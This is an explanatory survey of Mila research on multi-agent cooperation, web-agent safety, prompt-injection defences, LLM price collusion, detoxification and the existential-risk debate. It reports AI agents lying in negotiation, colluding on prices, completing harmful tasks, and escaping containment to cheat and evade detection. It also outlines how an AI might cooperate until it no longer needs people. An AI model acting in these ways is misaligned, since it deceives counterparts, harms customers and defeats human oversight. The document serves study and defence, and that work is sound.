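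Opponent-shaping methods take the other agent's learning into account. The first, LOLA, appeared in 2018 and calculated how the other agent's weights would change. The computation required grew with the square of the number of weights, which is far too much for a language model. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, including Courville, 2024) introduced a method that needs much less computation.

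Their method uses advantages. The advantage of an action is Q − V, where V is the total reward the agent can expect from the same situation on average. In an ordinary policy gradient, the advantage is the weight on the update. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's weight at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, summed over all earlier times k < t.

Here A¹ and A² are the advantages of the two agents, and β sets the strength of the new term. If the interaction has recently gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive and the update favours actions that are good for agent 2.

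Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and agent 1 had an advantage of +2 one step earlier. Its current action is worth −1 to itself and +3 to the other agent. The ordinary weight is −1, which discourages the action. The new weight is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, so agent 1 learns to return the favour. If the earlier advantage was −2, the new weight is −5.86, so agent 1 learns to withhold the benefit much more strongly than it would under ordinary RL.

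The formula assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own reward and prefers actions with higher Q. If agent 1 responds well to good treatment, treating it well becomes more valuable to agent 2, which then has a reason to continue. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents played much like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Duque and colleagues also proved that the new term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so agents that have settled into it may stay there.

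### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models learn from human text, which is full of cooperation, so they might be expected to avoid the problem. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in Courville's group with three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma:** The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that the model can't simply recall the textbook answer.
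- **Split No-Comm:** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. If their claims add up to more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The players divide ten coins. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before making their claims, and both see the hands afterwards.

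Ordinary RL made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. To estimate advantages, they ran several games with the same random events and compared each game's total reward with the average of the others. About half the time, the agent played against older versions of itself. Training requires access to the other player's advantages, but the trained agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

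In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against defectors they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average scores per round over eight seeds in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
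| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Defector with itself | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The new agents lost little to defectors and did much better with each other than defectors did. They also took advantage of players who always cooperated, especially in Split No-Comm, so they are not simply more generous. Simple instructions to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce equally robust cooperation in the other two games.

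Piche and colleagues used ordinary RL to train a small Qwen agent to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to take more than its share. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead. The comparison favours Advantage Alignment, because that agent had trained on the game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. GPT-OSS-120B also ran at low reasoning effort and could not learn during the experiment. Even so, a company that deploys a fixed model to negotiate could face an opponent that has practised against it.

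The researchers tested each part of the method by removing it on its own, using three seeds per test. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every game, and their score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. Without the older opponents, the score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about what two defectors would score. Without the comparison between games, the score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27.

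Training is still unreliable. In the reported experiments, 2 of 8 seeds became greedy, although the exact pattern differs between games. The method also failed to transfer to another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct. All three runs broke down, and the model's output became malformed after about 400 steps. These runs used Qwen's settings without further tuning, so the failure may come from the settings rather than the method. The games also have only two players, and it is unclear whom an agent should reward or punish when there are many.

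### Credit in the brain and agents that predict themselves

Blake Richards studies learning in brains as well as machines. When an animal makes a mistake, some of its synapses (the connections between neurons) should change, but each synapse has only local information about the error. This is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks by sending errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, but neuroscientists know of no mechanism in the brain that does exactly this. In 2017 Jordan Guerguiev, Timothy Lillicrap and Richards proposed an alternative based on the shape of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. These cells receive sensory input mainly near the cell body and feedback from higher areas mainly on distant branches. If the two stay separate, the feedback can tell a cell how to adjust its synapses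 without disturbing the signal it passes on. In 2021 Richards and others suggested that rapid bursts of spikes could carry the feedback while the overall rate of firing events carries the sensory signal. Simulated networks can learn in these ways, but it isn't known whether the cortex does.

Richards also co-wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a 13-author paper that presents a theory of how agents could learn among other learners. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out a weakness in opponent-shaping methods, including Advantage Alignment: they often assume that the other agents are not also shaping their opponents. If both agents model each other, each has to predict an agent that is predicting it, and so on without end.

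Their answer is an agent that predicts its own actions as well as the world. A standard Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about its environment, and raises the probability of those that predicted its observations well. An embedded Bayesian agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so its own behaviour is evidence about other agents. For example, if it runs on the same base model as another agent, its own actions help it predict what the other will do.

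The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical copies of an AI play one round of the game, shows the difference. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because its choice doesn't affect the other's and defecting earns more whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, since mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1. If the other agent is only similar and makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

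Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and its defenders object that cooperating doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents, because similarities between agents are real features of the world that a good predictor should use.

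Their convergence result assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives some positive probability, however small, to the universe it is actually in, including the true behaviour of all the agents. Under this assumption, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while the other agents are learning. The agents' behaviour then approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The result does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

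The condition is hard to meet. Agent 1's hypotheses must include agent 2's policy, but that policy depends on agent 2's beliefs about agent 1. Adding that policy to agent 1's hypotheses changes agent 1's behaviour, which agent 2's hypotheses may then not include. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity by constructing a set of hypotheses that covers every computable universe and also universes containing agents that reason with the same set. They give simpler universes a higher probability, and universes with similar agents take less information to describe, so these agents expect some similarity from the start. The theory is about idealised agents, since no real computer could weigh every computable universe.

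## Safety research at Mila and the dispute over existential risk

IVADO's safety and alignment group brings together professors from several universities, many of whom are at Mila. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* divides the group's work into three areas: biases and unsafe behaviour in language models, interpretability (explaining why a model gives the answers it does), and safe behaviour when several agents interact.

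Of the eight professors, only Courville and Pal appear among the leaders of the group's twelve projects. Courville is on four of them, covering biases in language models, vulnerabilities in web agents, robust autonomous agents and robust multi-agent learning. The multi-agent project continues his interest in the subject, which also led to his Advantage Alignment method. Pal shares the web-agent and autonomous-agent projects with him and also works on faithful self-explanations. A language model's explanation of its answer is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, but a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it.

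Bengio works on two projects. David Krueger has his own project to replicate findings of "scheming", in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

### Agents on the web

Siva Reddy of McGill, who shares the project on web agents, has measured how often such agents carry out harmful requests. *SafeArena* (2025), by Tur, Meade and colleagues in Reddy's group, tests agents on working imitations of a forum, an online shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. It includes 250 harmful tasks, 50 each for bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation. Each is paired with a harmless task that requires similar steps, such as sending a shop owner a thank-you note instead of a threat. The harmless tasks help distinguish agents that refuse harmful requests from agents that can't use the websites.

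GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the harmless ones, according to automatic checks of the results. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open model, completed 26.0% of the harmful tasks by the same checks. The abstract gives higher figures for harmful tasks, 34.7% for GPT-4o and 27.3% for Qwen, which appear to come from a language model that judged records of the runs. Which agent did worse depends on the method, so small differences between agents mean little.

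Refusals differed far more, from 64% of the harmful tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.7% for Qwen. Tur and colleagues also looked at the harmless tasks that each agent completed. Claude did not complete the harmful versions of 55% of these tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 22% for Qwen. All of these models date from 2024, so the results don't describe current agents. The tasks also state their harmful purpose openly, and a separate filter could catch many of them before they reached the agent.

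A web agent can also do harm when its user's request is innocent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), including Rish, studied a simple defence in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, in work supervised at the software company ServiceNow. Their "Sanitizer" is a second language model, given the user's request, that rewrites whatever a tool returns to leave out suspicious instructions before it reaches the agent. A "Minimizer" removes private data from what the agent sends to a tool if the tool doesn't need it.

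On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defence and never with the Sanitizer. With the Sanitizer, the agent also completed more of its tasks under attack (69% instead of 50%), but fewer when there was no attack (74% instead of 83%). Adding the Minimizer lowered the completion rate without an attack to 58% and did not improve security further on this test.

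The perfect score mostly reflects a weak test. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used stronger attacks, including some that adapted to the defence, 30% got past the Sanitizer in one part of AgentDojo, compared with 75.5% for a rival defence, PromptArmor. They also found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools on the agent. Once they removed this rule, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from 74% to 9%. The Sanitizer is cheap to run and clearly helps, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

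### Agents that set prices

Courville wants agents to learn to cooperate, but when competing firms cooperate on prices, they are colluding, and customers pay more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* (2026), by Riemer, Tosato, Rish and colleagues, tested whether language models collude without any agreement to do so. Two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. Under full competition the price would be $1.47, and a monopolist would charge $1.93.

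The agents started near the competitive price. They were instructed to maximise profit and could communicate only through their prices. Their prices averaged $1.67, and they earned 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

When the instructions also told them to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90, but the share of the extra profit fell to 19%. Customers paid more and the firms gained little, which looks more like bad pricing than better collusion. Riemer and colleagues draw the same conclusion and report that GPT-5.4 follows such instructions better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by a different team, also found that a simple instruction worked, bringing prices between two agents that valued future profits to 29% below the competitive level. The instruction may therefore fail only with small models. There is more evidence that models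 tend to collude when simply told to maximise profit, since earlier researchers had found this in models based on GPT-4.

The study also bears on whether a model's explanations are faithful, since a regulator might look for evidence of collusion in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers. The researchers changed the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal signals. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the agents earned between 1% and 78% of the extra profit from collusion. Another language model that read their reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of the seven models tried as judges could track the change. The intervention was artificial, and reasoning may be more informative in ordinary use. For example, when the researchers explicitly told the agents to collude, the reasoning did show it.

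Riemer, Rish and their co-authors want the law to require certification before such agents make market decisions. Certification would depend on how an agent behaves in realistic trials, because the reasons it gives are unreliable evidence.

### Removing what a model has learned

Precup's recent safety work deals with a related gap, between what a model writes and what it still encodes. Standard safety training makes toxic text less likely but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in the network, and a little further training can bring the toxic text back. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to erase that knowledge from the model's internal representations. Precup and Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, co-wrote the paper.

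Their method, REPO, uses prompts that each have one harmless and one toxic continuation. As a language model reads text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a representation, and it predicts the next token from the last of these. REPO attaches a small network, the detector, which tries to tell from a token's representation whether it belongs to a toxic continuation. The language model trains to defeat the detector, much as a GAN's generator trains against its discriminator. It minimises

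α · L_keep − (1 − α) · L_detect,

where L_detect is the detector's error and L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. Without L_keep, the model could defeat the detector by making every representation the same, which would ruin it. If the representations of toxic text come to match those of harmless text, the predictions match too, and the model stops continuing in a toxic direction.

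The table compares REPO with DPO, a common method that raises the probability of preferred text relative to rejected text. The scores are an automatic tool's estimates of how likely a reader is to find the output toxic, on prompts outside the training set. "Retraining" means further training on ten toxic examples.

| Model and method | Original | After detoxifying | After retraining | Under adversarial prompts |
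|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 |

REPO's advantage is modest before any attack and larger afterwards. After the edit, Gemma scored 42.2% on a general knowledge test, compared with 41.8% before, so the edit did no visible damage. But retraining recovered part of the toxicity, especially in GPT-2, so the erasure is incomplete. The largest model tested had about 2 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. Toxic language is also easier to pair with a harmless alternative than, for example, knowledge of how to make a weapon.

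### Krueger's case for existential risk

Safety is one of several interests for the professors above, whereas Krueger's whole programme, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger* profile, is about reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He did his graduate studies in Montreal with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Courville. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he already feared extinction from superintelligent AI when he arrived there. He had hoped experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about it.

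His best-known experiment, from his time at Cambridge, shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

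They called this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and it trained where keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues gave it more keys than chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

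Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two goals they had to separate. A developer training a general-purpose agent may not know which unintended goal the agent might learn. The paper, published at ICML in 2022, covers small game-playing agents, so it demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how common the problem is in current models.

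Krueger has also argued that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need their labour, spending and taxes. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and most people lose their wages and bargaining power. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

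Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters could try to protect jobs by law, but companies that have grown rich from AI could spend money to change the law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible concrete plan to prevent this.

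*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for important work, those people would keep some leverage. The political steps are also uncertain, because voters who see their wages disappearing could demand shares in AI companies or a guaranteed income while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues consider such payments but doubt that they would preserve people's influence. Their argument identifies a real pressure but does not show that every attempt to resist it would fail.

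Krueger has increasingly turned to politics. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS". In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. Evitable said in its funding appeal that it planned to make the midterm elections a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue.

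### The case against making extinction a priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Evitable credits Krueger with initiating it. Blake Richards and two other Mila professors, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, wrote a reply in the magazine *Noema*, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Google team where Richards has a second post. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but deny that this is likely enough to be a global priority.

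Richards and colleagues argue mainly from biology. They dispute the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one, since plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction of animals far more intelligent than themselves. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment. AI does none of these by itself. It depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive.

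That would change only if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines to chip factories. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Weapons are another checkpoint. Giving even a stupid AI control of nuclear weapons would be dangerous, which is reason enough for governments to refuse.

They also compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every other problem, and debate becomes pointless. Because attention and money are limited, they argue, work on extinction takes time away from surveillance, disinformation, biased systems and job losses, whereas work on those problems does not hold back work on extinction.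 They still want some research on existential risk, particularly on manipulative behaviour that emerges unintentionally.

### The replies

The essay's strongest argument is that AI depends on people, which is true for now because no AI system can run power stations and chip factories without them. But this means only that an AI would need some people for some time. An AI that understood this could cooperate until it no longer needed them, and it would have no reason to leave them in charge in the meantime.

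The checkpoints help only if someone stops at them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that any firm or country that paused would fall behind one that didn't, so each step could look reasonable to the people taking it.

In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so it is unreasonable to bet everyone's life on it stalling. This argument does not depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is therefore about the probability, which neither side can reliably measure. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) adds that preparing for other problems is meaningless if humanity dies out.

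Richards and colleagues also ask why people who believe in the danger don't call for an end to AI research. They suspect that most researchers would reject this and so don't fully believe in the danger. This argument doesn't apply to Krueger, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In September 2026 he said that slowing down would not be enough, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*.

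Bengio increasingly bases his case on things that have already happened. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. In 2023 Richards and colleagues could still treat autonomous misbehaviour on this scale as hypothetical. The incidents don't show that AI can survive without people, but the agents' attempts to avoid detection weaken the 2023 essay's assurance that people will notice the danger in time.

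The two sides also want different laws. Bengio told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). Richards and colleagues reject nuclear-style regulation and warn that limits on releasing models openly, which make sense against a rogue AI, could reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

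Some of the safety research at Mila depends on open release, the policy Pineau represented at Meta. Precup's group had to edit the internals of GPT-2 and Gemma, and Rish's co-authors had to alter DeepSeek's internal signals, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and anyone who has them can try to train away its safeguards, as in the retraining tests on REPO.

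Working on safety does not place a professor on either side of the dispute. Sridhar, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is on two projects in IVADO's safety group, one with Bengio and one with Courville. This is consistent with the essay, which calls for more safety research but argues that it should focus on harms people already face.
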